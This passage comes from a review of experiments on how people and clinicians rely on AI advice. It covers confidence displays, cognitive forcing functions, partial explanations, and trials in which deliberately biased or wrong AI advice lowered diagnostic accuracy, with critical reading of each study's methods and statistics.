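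Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marking doubtful words may make people more accepting because, when only a few words are dark red, the rest may look reliable. The score is also a poor guide to truth, because a model can give a word a low probability when several other words would have worked as well. Some participants said the shading guided their attention, while others called it "visual noise".

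People who saw the diagram of reasoning steps checked less before answering. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people with no display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The researchers think people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside checking. This is worrying because good sources were among the few additions that helped people in the experiments on explanations.

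The drop in searching was selective, though. People with the diagram searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong, about as often as people without a display searched overall, but on only 16% of those it got right. Although their searching was better aimed, they overrelied on the AI about as much as people without the diagram. Many participants couldn't resolve the questions the AI got wrong even after searching. One reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the results, but got half the answers right.

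The diagram lowered people's confidence in their own answers by about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, and the whole-answer score lowered it by about 0.2. People were right on only about two thirds of the questions, so some loss of confidence may have been appropriate, but it did not improve their answers.

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of detail because its three realistic designs differ in more than how finely they divide the answer. They show uncertainty as a bar, a diagram or red shading, and the researchers calculated the word scores differently from the other two. They also did little to correct the model's overconfidence, because they wanted to test what real systems would show. More informative scores might have produced different results.

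### Confidence compared with other aids

Results for confidence scores look better in *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), which tested six aids on one task. The 108 participants, 18 per aid, chose which of two photographed meals was better for someone with type 2 diabetes. For each of 20 pairs, they first chose alone, then could change their choice after seeing the AI's suggestion and again after seeing their assigned aid.

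People who saw only the AI's suggestion could barely tell good advice from bad. They accepted 74% of the wrong suggestions and rejected 20% of the right ones, a sensitivity of about 0.2. The AI didn't cause all the wrong choices people accepted, since they had already picked the wrong meal by themselves in 58% of the cases where it was wrong. But when they had first picked the right meal and the AI suggested the wrong one, they switched 46% of the time.

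Of the six aids, confidence scores had the clearest benefit. They significantly improved accuracy and made people better at following right suggestions and rejecting wrong ones. A chart of the AI's and the person's past performance had a borderline effect on accuracy. Asking people to enter their own confidence and estimate the AI's had no significant effect, and neither did asking them questions about the meals. The results for written and visual explanations are hard to use because Chen and colleagues mix up the two labels in places.

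This is weaker evidence for confidence scores than it seems. The researchers mainly compared each group with its own earlier choices, so a significant gain with one aid but not another does not show that the first is better. With 18 people per group, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

Alongside the AI's confidence, the display also showed an estimate of how likely the participant was to choose correctly. A language model produced this estimate from the participant's earlier choices, but its prompt also included the correct answer to the current question. If the answer influenced the estimate, participants had help that no real system could give them.

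### Calibrating the person's own confidence

To use an AI's confidence score well, people need to compare it with their own confidence. Someone who is 60% sure should usually defer to an AI that is 90% sure, but should keep their own answer if the AI is only 55% sure. This works only if people's confidence matches their accuracy, and Ma and colleagues found that it often doesn't. In their first study, people with worse-calibrated confidence tended to show both more overreliance and more underreliance on the AI.

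In their second study, which didn't involve an AI, they tried to make people's confidence better match their accuracy. They divided 241 people into four groups and asked them to predict incomes. One group had to name reasons why their prediction might be wrong before stating their confidence. Another could bet up to ten coins on each prediction. The third group started with 20 practice predictions, learned after each one whether they had been right and whether they had been over- or underconfident, and then saw a chart of their record. The fourth group had no help.

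All three methods made people's predictions more accurate, but only practice with feedback and looking for opposing reasons improved calibration. People found looking for reasons more mentally demanding. Those who received no help had the worst-calibrated confidence, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate than either of the two better-calibrated groups did. An interface that simply asks people how sure they are will have the same problem.

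In the third study, 57 people did the practice with feedback and 60 did not, and then everyone saw an AI's predictions with its confidence. People who had practised were more likely to follow whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. Their underreliance was lower, but their overreliance was not significantly different. Their final decisions were more accurate than those of the other group and those of the AI alone, which was 75% accurate.

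Much of that improvement had little to do with how people used the AI. Those who had practised were right 78% of the time before seeing its advice, and the advice did not significantly raise their accuracy. They had also seen 20 more cases with the correct answers, so some of the benefit probably came from learning to predict incomes.

Following whoever is more confident, the person or the AI, can also lead to errors. Ma and colleagues chose 20 cases for their first study, and the AI's confidence was misleading on seven of them. It was low for six right answers and high for one wrong answer. On cases of this kind in the third study, people who had practised made more errors than people who hadn't, but they made fewer on the rest. Calibrating people's confidence made them use the AI's score more consistently, whether or not the score was misleading.

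*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) proposes deliberately raising or lowering people's self-confidence. In the experiment, 121 people predicted whether share prices would rise or fall. When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its prediction 42% of the time if their confidence was low and 23% if it was high.

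From these differences they calculate that shaping people's confidence could improve decisions by up to nearly 50%, but they did not test such an intervention. The calculation lowers people's confidence when the AI is right and raises it when the AI is wrong. Like the maze path that turned blue, this requires a system that can already detect the error. If the system can't, lowering people's confidence would make them accept more of the AI's predictions, right or wrong.

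### Whether the AI's confidence separates right from wrong

All of these designs need the AI to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, varied how closely the AI's confidence tracked whether it was right. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People answered alone, then saw advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence from a simulated AI that was right half the time.

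On eight puzzles, right answers came with high confidence and wrong ones with low confidence, and the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points. On seven other puzzles, the confidence was reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. People followed wrong advice more readily when it came with high confidence, and they often rejected right advice that came with low confidence. The 18-point gap is large, though some of it may be because the two sets contained different puzzles in a fixed order.

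Fregosi and colleagues call the reversed labels miscalibrated, but the term usually means that confidence is too high or too low overall. That kind of miscalibration is less harmful if people have a chance to learn. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people each judge 50 times whether an AI had correctly named the more common colour in a cloud of moving dots. The colours were actually equally common, so people could rely only on the AI's confidence. After each judgement, they found out whether they had been right.

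People facing an overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19% in the last ten. By then they judged 87% of its answers correctly, about as well as people whose AI had been neither over- nor underconfident (86%). The researchers describe the learning with a simple equation, in which c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the chance the person gives it of being right:

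log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. On average, people started with a b of about 0.6 and a w of about 0.7, which means they took a stated 50% to mean about 65%. People working with an overconfident AI could learn to lower b. A fourth group had to learn a negative w, because high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of them never learned to judge its answers reliably. Fewer than 15% failed in each of the other groups.

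Li and Steyvers made this learning possible by giving their AI a very informative confidence score. Someone who knew the pattern could have used the score to correctly judge about 97% of the answers as right or wrong, and right answers almost always had higher scores than wrong ones. For the language models that Steyvers and colleagues tested, the right answer had the higher confidence in only 75% to 78% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Chatbot users also seldom find out after each answer whether it was right. A wrong answer given with high confidence will be missed by a person who checks only doubtful answers, and by a system that sends only those answers to a person.

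## Interfaces that make people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing functions are interface steps that make people think before they can accept an AI's output, for instance by having them answer the question themselves first. Unlike confidence displays, they don't depend on the AI's confidence being informative.

The idea comes from medicine, where doctors often misdiagnose patients despite having the knowledge they need. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite surveys that put the diagnostic error rate at about 10 to 15% and attribute three quarters of the errors to cognitive causes. One remedy is to teach doctors about common biases in advance. Another is to interrupt them as they decide, with a checklist, a diagnostic time-out (a pause to reconsider the diagnosis) or a requirement to rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which applied the idea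 to AI recommendations, cites evidence that such interruptions improve diagnoses more than teaching does.

Their reasoning rests on dual-process theory, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised as the difference between fast and slow thinking. Fast thinking is automatic and uses rules of thumb. Slow thinking is deliberate and takes effort, so people avoid it when a rule of thumb seems good enough. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people seldom study each of an AI's explanations. Instead, they form a general impression of how competent the AI is, and the mere presence of explanations can improve that impression. An interruption might make them switch to slow thinking and examine the explanation in front of them. (Vasconcelos and colleagues instead see forcing functions as changing how much effort each option takes.)

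If this account is right, making people think before they accept an output should help them tell right outputs from wrong ones. An interruption that only makes them wary will lead them to reject more outputs of both kinds.

### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. People chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested a replacement, with estimates of how much carbohydrate it would save and how similar it would taste. On a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing an ingredient that contained few. People could spot this mistake by looking carefully at the photograph.

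The analysis covered 199 crowdworkers. Each completed two blocks of 12 scored questions, with three wrong suggestions in each block, and used a different, randomly chosen version of the interface for each. The paper reports six versions:

- No AI: people saw only the photograph and the two lists.
- Explanation: the AI's suggestion and its reasons appeared immediately.
- Uncertainty: this was the same, but the AI also gave its confidence when it was unsure.
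- On demand: people had to click a button to see the suggestion and reasons.
- Update: people chose by themselves, then saw the suggestion and reasons and could change their choice.
- Wait: people saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestion and reasons.

The forcing functions are "on demand", "update" and "wait". The researchers thought that people would pay more attention to advice they had asked for, wonder why the AI disagreed with an answer they had already given, and form their own view while they waited.

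Later accounts often get these designs wrong. A 2025 news article in Communications of the ACM, *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, describes them as a checklist or a timer that stops people from answering too quickly. In a study of AI plans, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) write that people had to consider why the AI's suggestion might be wrong. The experiment did neither, so it is not evidence that checklists or questions of that kind work.

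The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, and neither did the two plain explanation designs, so the researchers mainly compared one group of designs with the other. The table shows how people chose the ingredient to remove.

| Outcome | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
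| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient (overreliance) | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose a different wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was right (approximate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The last row follows from the first two, since the AI was right on nine of the twelve questions in each block.

Making people think before they accepted the AI's answer reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points but barely changed overall accuracy. People did about 19 points better on the quarter of questions the AI got wrong and about 5 points worse on the three quarters it got right, for a net gain of about 1 point.

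The AI's wrong suggestions still made people much less accurate. People with a forcing function found the right ingredient on 27% of these questions, compared with 49% for people without an AI, so forcing prevented less than half of the drop in accuracy that the wrong advice caused. This is surprising for the "update" design, where people chose an answer by themselves before they saw the suggestion. If its results were close to those of the other two forcing designs, many people must have abandoned a right answer once the AI disagreed.

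For the complete decision, which also required choosing the best substitute, forcing raised the share of right answers from 3% to 9% when the AI was wrong. Overreliance was 26% with forcing and 30% without it, not a significant difference. These rates are lower because people counted as relying on the AI only if they matched both parts of its suggestion.

### What people thought of being forced

The experiment's ratings only weakly support the claim that people least like the designs that help them most, which is its best-known conclusion after the fall in overreliance. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the plain ones (2.95 against 2.64). With the forcing designs, they also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither of these differences was significant. They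 found the two kinds of design equally difficult and preferred both to working without an AI.

Buçinca and colleagues also base the conclusion on correlations. People who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But these correlations could appear even if everyone used the same interface, because people who trust an AI more are likely to accept more of its mistakes.

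A 15-minute paid session cannot show whether people would tolerate forcing functions in daily use. In the news article, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva expects doctors and lawyers to accept some friction when the stakes are high, but says that users of consumer products usually abandon systems that demand mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. The system would have to predict those cases partly from the AI's own uncertainty, so it could still miss mistakes the AI makes confidently.

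### Need for cognition

Some people enjoy hard thinking more than others. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition and measure it with a questionnaire, which assesses motivation rather than ability. Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing functions would mainly help people who already like to think, so they gave participants four of the questionnaire's items and split the participants into two groups at the median score.

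| Need for cognition | Interface | Overreliance | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Underreliance (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Plain explanations | 77% | 8% | 15% |
| High | Forcing functions | 57% | 29% | 19% |
| Low | Plain explanations | 50% | 9% | 43% |
| Low | Forcing functions | 37% | 26% | 50% |

The researchers concluded that forcing mostly benefited people with a high need for cognition. Overreliance fell significantly only in that half of the participants, and only that half made significantly better complete decisions when the AI was wrong (from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to about 6% in the other half). But the gap was much smaller for the choice of which ingredient to remove, where people with a high need for cognition improved by 21 points and people with a low need by 17, both significant gains. The researchers analysed each half separately, which is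 a weak way to show that one half gained more than the other.

The table also shows that, with plain explanations, people with a high need for cognition accepted far more of the AI's wrong suggestions than the others did. This contradicts the idea that overreliance comes from disliking thinking. But the others weren't better at spotting errors. When the AI was wrong, they chose a different wrong ingredient 38% of the time, compared with 16% for the high-need group, and they also rejected many more of the AI's right suggestions. They may have paid less attention to the AI, the photograph or both.

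The half of participants with a high need for cognition seemed to benefit more from forcing, but it also made them trust the AI less and like the system less. The other half's ratings barely changed.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites evidence that people with a high need for cognition also benefit more when an AI gives reasons without recommending an answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing functions did not reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

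### Showing only part of the explanation

Designers can also force people to think by using partial explanations, which show some of the AI's reasoning or solution and leave people to work out the rest. Sander de Jong and colleagues tested this in 2025 in two experiments, with 264 and 210 participants. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary, people who saw partial solutions relied less on wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but more than people who saw the complete solution.

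This is some evidence against the theory behind cognitive forcing. If people overrely on AI because they don't think hard enough about the explanations they see, having to complete an explanation should help more than reading it in full. Instead, people caught more errors when the interface gave them more to check. Partial solutions might have helped more than no explanation entirely because of the information they contained, and not because people had to fill in the gaps.

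The effort of checking explains the order of the results more easily, as in the maze experiments. People can follow each step of a complete solution and find the fault, but with a partial one they have to do some of the task themselves before they can compare their answer with the AI's. Finding an error may still require slow thinking, but making the task more laborious doesn't reliably make people think slowly. Greater suspicion is not an obvious explanation for the advantage of full solutions, because they seem unlikely to make people more suspicious than partial ones do.

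De Jong and colleagues' forcing function changed the explanation itself and removed some of the evidence people needed, whereas the meal experiment kept the explanation the same and changed what people did before they saw it. The results therefore do not show that forcing is useless once people have a complete explanation.

### Questions about an AI's plan

When an AI writes a report or an essay, the person has to judge much more than a single answer. Many systems now also show a plan of the steps they will take. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether questions about the plan would help people find its mistakes. In July and August 2025, 214 people in Britain and the United States reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced in advance for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting.

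Three of the five plans contained a planted error: an inappropriate step, a missing step, or unnecessary extra steps. Each error carried over into the draft. People could see both the plan and the draft before they answered any questions, so they were reviewing finished work rather than approving a plan for an agent to carry out.

Everyone rated how ready the work was, completed whatever forcing function their group had, rated the work again and wrote feedback for the AI. There were four groups:

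- Assumptions (45 people): they picked at least one step of the plan and said what the AI had assumed in choosing it. They could select an answer or write their own.
- What if (50 people): they picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- Both (59 people): they answered the questions about assumptions and then the "what if" questions.
- Neither (60 people): they clicked a button to proceed.

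The researchers read the written feedback to see whether people had found the planted errors. They counted accepting a faulty plan or draft as overreliance and rejecting an error-free one as underreliance.

Overreliance was lowest in the group asked about assumptions and highest in the group asked "what if" questions, and this difference was significant. But the group asked about assumptions did not have significantly lower overreliance than the group asked no questions, so the paper's conclusion that questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively is too strong.

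A further analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, was inconclusive. It estimated 33% for questions about assumptions, 42% for both kinds of question, 52% for neither and 58% for "what if" questions. The paper labels these figures as accuracy, but that would reverse its main results, so they are probably the shares of wrong judgements. One test found a clear difference between questions about assumptions and no questions (p = 0.002), but another, which corrected for the number of comparisons, did not (p = 0.33).

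The questions did not significantly change overall reported workload. People found the assumptions questions alone less mentally demanding than both sets together.

People rated the combination of both sets of questions as significantly more helpful than either set alone, but it did not reduce overreliance significantly compared with any other group. Ghosh and colleagues also write that people found "what if" questions more helpful than assumptions, but that difference was not significant. In separate interviews, 12 people tried both kinds of question and the version without any, and six preferred assumptions while four preferred "what if".

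The interviews suggest why the assumptions questions might have worked. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to begin checking it. When the interface asked about assumptions, they went back to a step in the plan and realised that it relied on information the task had not provided. Others returned to source documents they had barely looked at. "What if" questions ask people to imagine a different plan, which may distract them from what is wrong with the present one.

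However, the result may instead reflect the extra information about the plan that people who considered assumptions received. GPT-4o had written answer options about the assumptions behind each step, and some of these may have pointed towards the error, while the "what if" questions followed a fixed template. A fairer comparison would have given both groups equally specific material.

### Whether forcing only makes people suspicious

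Vasconcelos and colleagues object that the forcing functions in the meal experiment reduced reliance on right suggestions as well as wrong ones. Underreliance did rise, from about 28% to about 33%, but it should have risen further if people had only become more suspicious.

With plain explanations, overreliance was 64% and underreliance was 28%, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.2. If forcing had only made people more willing to reject suggestions, underreliance would have risen to about 43% as overreliance fell to 48%. It was actually 33%, which implies a sensitivity of about 0.5. This calculation is rough, and the margins of error are wide enough that the gain could be due to chance.

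What people chose instead of the AI's wrong suggestions is better evidence. With forcing, right answers rose by 19 points, while the share of other wrong ingredients stayed almost the same (27% and 26%). If forcing had only made people suspicious, they would have chosen other wrong ingredients more often too, since people without an AI were wrong about half the time on the same meals. At least some people must therefore have looked at the meal more carefully.

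The jar-guessing task supports the objection much more strongly, because having to finish the AI's calculation made people use both good and bad advice less. Bo and colleagues suggest that people who were satisfied with their own estimate may not have thought the calculation worth finishing. If so, the extra step discouraged people from consulting the advice at all rather than making them think about it.

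On the law questions, the AI argued for an answer without stating which one it was. Overreliance fell significantly, and people spent significantly longer on the advice. They also followed good advice somewhat less often, and the combined measure of appropriate reliance improved, but neither of these changes was statistically significant.

In the experiment on AI plans, people who considered assumptions had the lowest overreliance and the lowest underreliance, while people with no questions had the highest underreliance. Suspicion would have had the opposite effect on underreliance, although none of those differences were significant. The "what if" group also had to stop and think, yet they accepted more faulty work than any other group, so interrupting people does not necessarily make them more suspicious or more accurate.

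Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, argued on a statistics blog in 2022 that researchers should treat simple interruptions as a baseline. The effect of an interruption shows how much people gain just from paying attention, and a more elaborate design should do better than that. The "what if" questions are close to such a baseline for the questions about assumptions, because both made people stop and think about the same plan. By that standard, the assumptions questions did add a benefit, but it could have come from either a better subject for thought or the hints in GPT-4o's answer options.

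## Clinicians who receive wrong AI advice

Most participants in the experiments so far had no training in the task and lost at most a small bonus when they accepted a wrong answer. Clinicians know much more about the cases they judge, so they might catch errors that a crowdworker would miss. Researchers usually test this with vignettes, short descriptions of a patient that may include test results or scans.

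### A biased model and its explanations

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published one of the largest of these trials in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 2023. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

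The clinicians judged two vignettes without AI and six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a systematically biased model made them for the other three. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation that highlighted parts of the X-ray. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI.

| Model | Accuracy without explanations (change, 95% interval) | Accuracy with explanations (change, 95% interval) |
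|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% (+2.9, 0.5 to 5.2) | 77.4% (+4.4, 2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | 61.7% (−11.3, −15.5 to −7.2) | 63.9% (−9.1, −13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model lowered performance about four times as much as the standard model raised it. Explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased model, and this improvement was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so explanations could still have a useful benefit, but they are very unlikely to recover the whole loss.

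Some of the explanations showed the fault openly. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes a model biased to diagnose heart failure in overweight people, whose explanation highlighted body fat. This resembles the maze path that went through a wall, except that anyone can see that a wall blocks a path. Jabbour said in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. To notice the error, a clinician has to know that highlights mark what drove the prediction, and then ask why fat should matter.

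### Wrong advice from language models

The clinicians in Jabbour's study saw predictions from an image model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which physicians could choose whether to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. For half of them, the advice on three of the six vignettes contained deliberate errors.

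Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The lower score is an average over six vignettes, three of which came with flawed advice. If the errors lowered scores only on those three, the loss there was about 28 points.

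This gap is not directly comparable with Jabbour's 11 points. Jabbour's baseline was clinicians without AI, while the Pakistani comparison group had good advice, so part of the 14-point gap comes from the benefit of good advice. Physicians were evidently still susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of training, but the trial cannot show how much the training helped because everyone took it.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a Spanish simulation in which 13 family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. When the AI assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, physicians who could see it gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for physicians who couldn't see it. Showing the suggestion might therefore have caused only the 17-point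 difference, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The assistant's maker, Medsys AI, took part in the study.

The form of the advice may matter a good deal. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from scans. One group had no AI. The other groups saw either GPT-4's answer alone, its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or its step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

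| Advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first item) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges separate wrong diagnoses that came with correct explanations from those that came with incorrect ones. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify errors. The last column doesn't support that conclusion, since radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted about as many wrong diagnoses as those who saw only the answer. Some of the advantage of seeing the reasoning came from better advice. The advantage remained significant when the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but not when they kept only the cases on which all three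 versions were right or all three were wrong.

Doctors who saw the list mostly took the first item, even though they are trained to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. Some of the gap between groups may reflect how tempting the particular errors were, because the AI's wrong answers fell on different cases in each group and there were only four to seven of them.

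### When the citations seem to support the error

Links to sources were among the few additions that improved volunteers' sensitivity, but Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, give a reason for caution. In their study, 46 physicians, nearly all qualified specialists, each answered 16 dermatology questions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own answer.

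Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In the 48 decisions where the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did.

These physicians had read the evidence, which most of the volunteers never opened. Reading it helped when the passages visibly failed to support the answer, but not when a passage was about the right disease or drug without establishing the AI's claim. The numbers are small, and the citations were not randomly assigned. Physicians rated them after seeing the AI's answer, so those already wavering may have been more willing to call a passage supportive. Chanda and colleagues propose that systems indicate whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject.

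### Judging the case before seeing the advice

The physicians in Chanda's study all committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, a procedure known as a cognitive forcing function, and they still gave up a third of their right answers when the AI was wrong. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders in 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students. Participants classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal in four blocks of ten. Half saw the AI's classification before giving their own, and the rest saw it afterwards.

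The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy from 90% in the first block to 60%, 50% and finally zero. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%, although every block used the same ten recordings and the unaided judgements of those who answered before seeing the AI's advice did not get worse.

Answering first did not help overall. In the last block, where every wrong answer meant agreeing with the AI, overreliance was 48% among participants who answered first and 35% among those who did not. This difference is weak evidence that answering first made overreliance worse, because each group had only 24 people and the researchers had deliberately mismatched sound and picture in that block. Afterwards, only one in eight participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable.

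Participants' confidence in their own first judgements fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt what they had heard when they disagreed with the system.

Orson Xu and colleagues got a contrasting result when they tested AI advice on skin conditions with lay people and primary care physicians (Nature Medicine, August 2026). According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, both groups deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming a view, and physicians did so particularly when the suggestion came with a language model's explanation. Perhaps a first judgement protects people only if they have good reason to stand by it. Schlicker's participants may not have had one, since they rated their own skill at listening to hearts as middling.

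Late advice may also be less useful when it is right. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians who had not yet formed a hypothesis but barely helped those who had. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues), which had 70 clinicians, early and late advice both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. We can learn little from that comparison about cases where the AI was wrong, because it measures overall performance.

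### What vignettes leave out

A clinician reading a vignette can't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) made some of this possible by putting 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. The physicians set doses of fluid and a blood pressure drug for six patients with sepsis, saw an AI's recommended doses, and said whether they would stop the AI from giving its doses automatically.

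The physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. (The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones, but that includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion.) These rates imply a sensitivity of about 1.5, far above that of most volunteers in the earlier experiments. The ward setting may explain part of the difference, but the errors were also easier to see. The researchers defined "unsafe" as an extreme dose and acknowledge that this could inflate the stopping rate. They had also told the physicians that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively, which is less reassuring than a claim of 96% accuracy.

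Eye-tracking data from 19 of the physicians showed that they looked more at the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe, but not more at its explanations. They also did not go back to the chart or the patient to work out what was wrong. They apparently recognised a bad dose from what they already knew.

Even this simulation had no time pressure or competing patients, and participants in these studies could not harm a patient or be held accountable for a mistake. Accountability might make clinicians check more carefully, or it might make them reluctant to overrule a system their hospital has approved. These experiments cannot show which.

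These experiments also contain far more errors than a hospital would knowingly tolerate. Half of the AI predictions in Jabbour's trial came from the biased model. Chanda and colleagues used an AI's real mistakes, but even that AI was wrong in about one decision in eight. Rarer errors change both the total harm and people's vigilance. If the effects in Jabbour's trial stayed the same at lower error rates, showing clinicians the model's predictions without explanations would lower their average accuracy only when more than about a fifth of those predictions were biased. Below that, average accuracy would improve even though some patients, such as those who are overweight, received worse diagnoses.

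### Whether expertise protects against errors

Expertise reduced overreliance in studies that compared people on the same task, but did not eliminate it. The most direct test, reported in the preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025), included 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. When the AI was wrong, its answer alone lowered lay people's accuracy by 14.6%, and adding an explanation from a language model increased the drop to 21.1%, according to Digital Health Insights. The physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students, who had the knowledge but little practice, deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

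Specialists can be much less resilient than that. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

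Some of the apparent resistance to wrong advice is reluctance to use the AI. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2025 study of dermatologists, found that they kept 86% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but switched only 10% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. If anything, they were slightly more likely to abandon a right answer (14%) than to correct a wrong one. Chanda's physicians gave in to wrong advice more often (35%) but also took right advice far more often (64%), so they were much better at telling the two apart. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found the same pattern more widely. Senior clinicians trusted AI less, but individuals often couldn't tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones.

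In the simulated ward, seniority mainly affected how often physicians asked for a second opinion. Juniors asked 70% of the time and seniors 28%, but they stopped similar shares of unsafe recommendations (79% and 83%). Counting those requests, juniors stopped or escalated 94% of unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%. An interface that makes it easy to ask a colleague might therefore protect patients from errors that a junior doctor suspects but won't overrule alone, provided a colleague is available.

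Medical training seems to help least when clinicians have no relevant medical knowledge to check the advice against. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels did not predict how well the drug worked, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with it and 20% without it. The physicians saw each outcome immediately.

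The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and afterwards rated it more effective in the first group (70 against 51 out of 100, where the right answer was 50 for both). An earlier experiment with lay volunteers had produced the same pattern. Following the labels also kept the physicians from seeing evidence that the labels were wrong, because on average they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered without the drug.

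## Delays, deadlines and the spacing of checks

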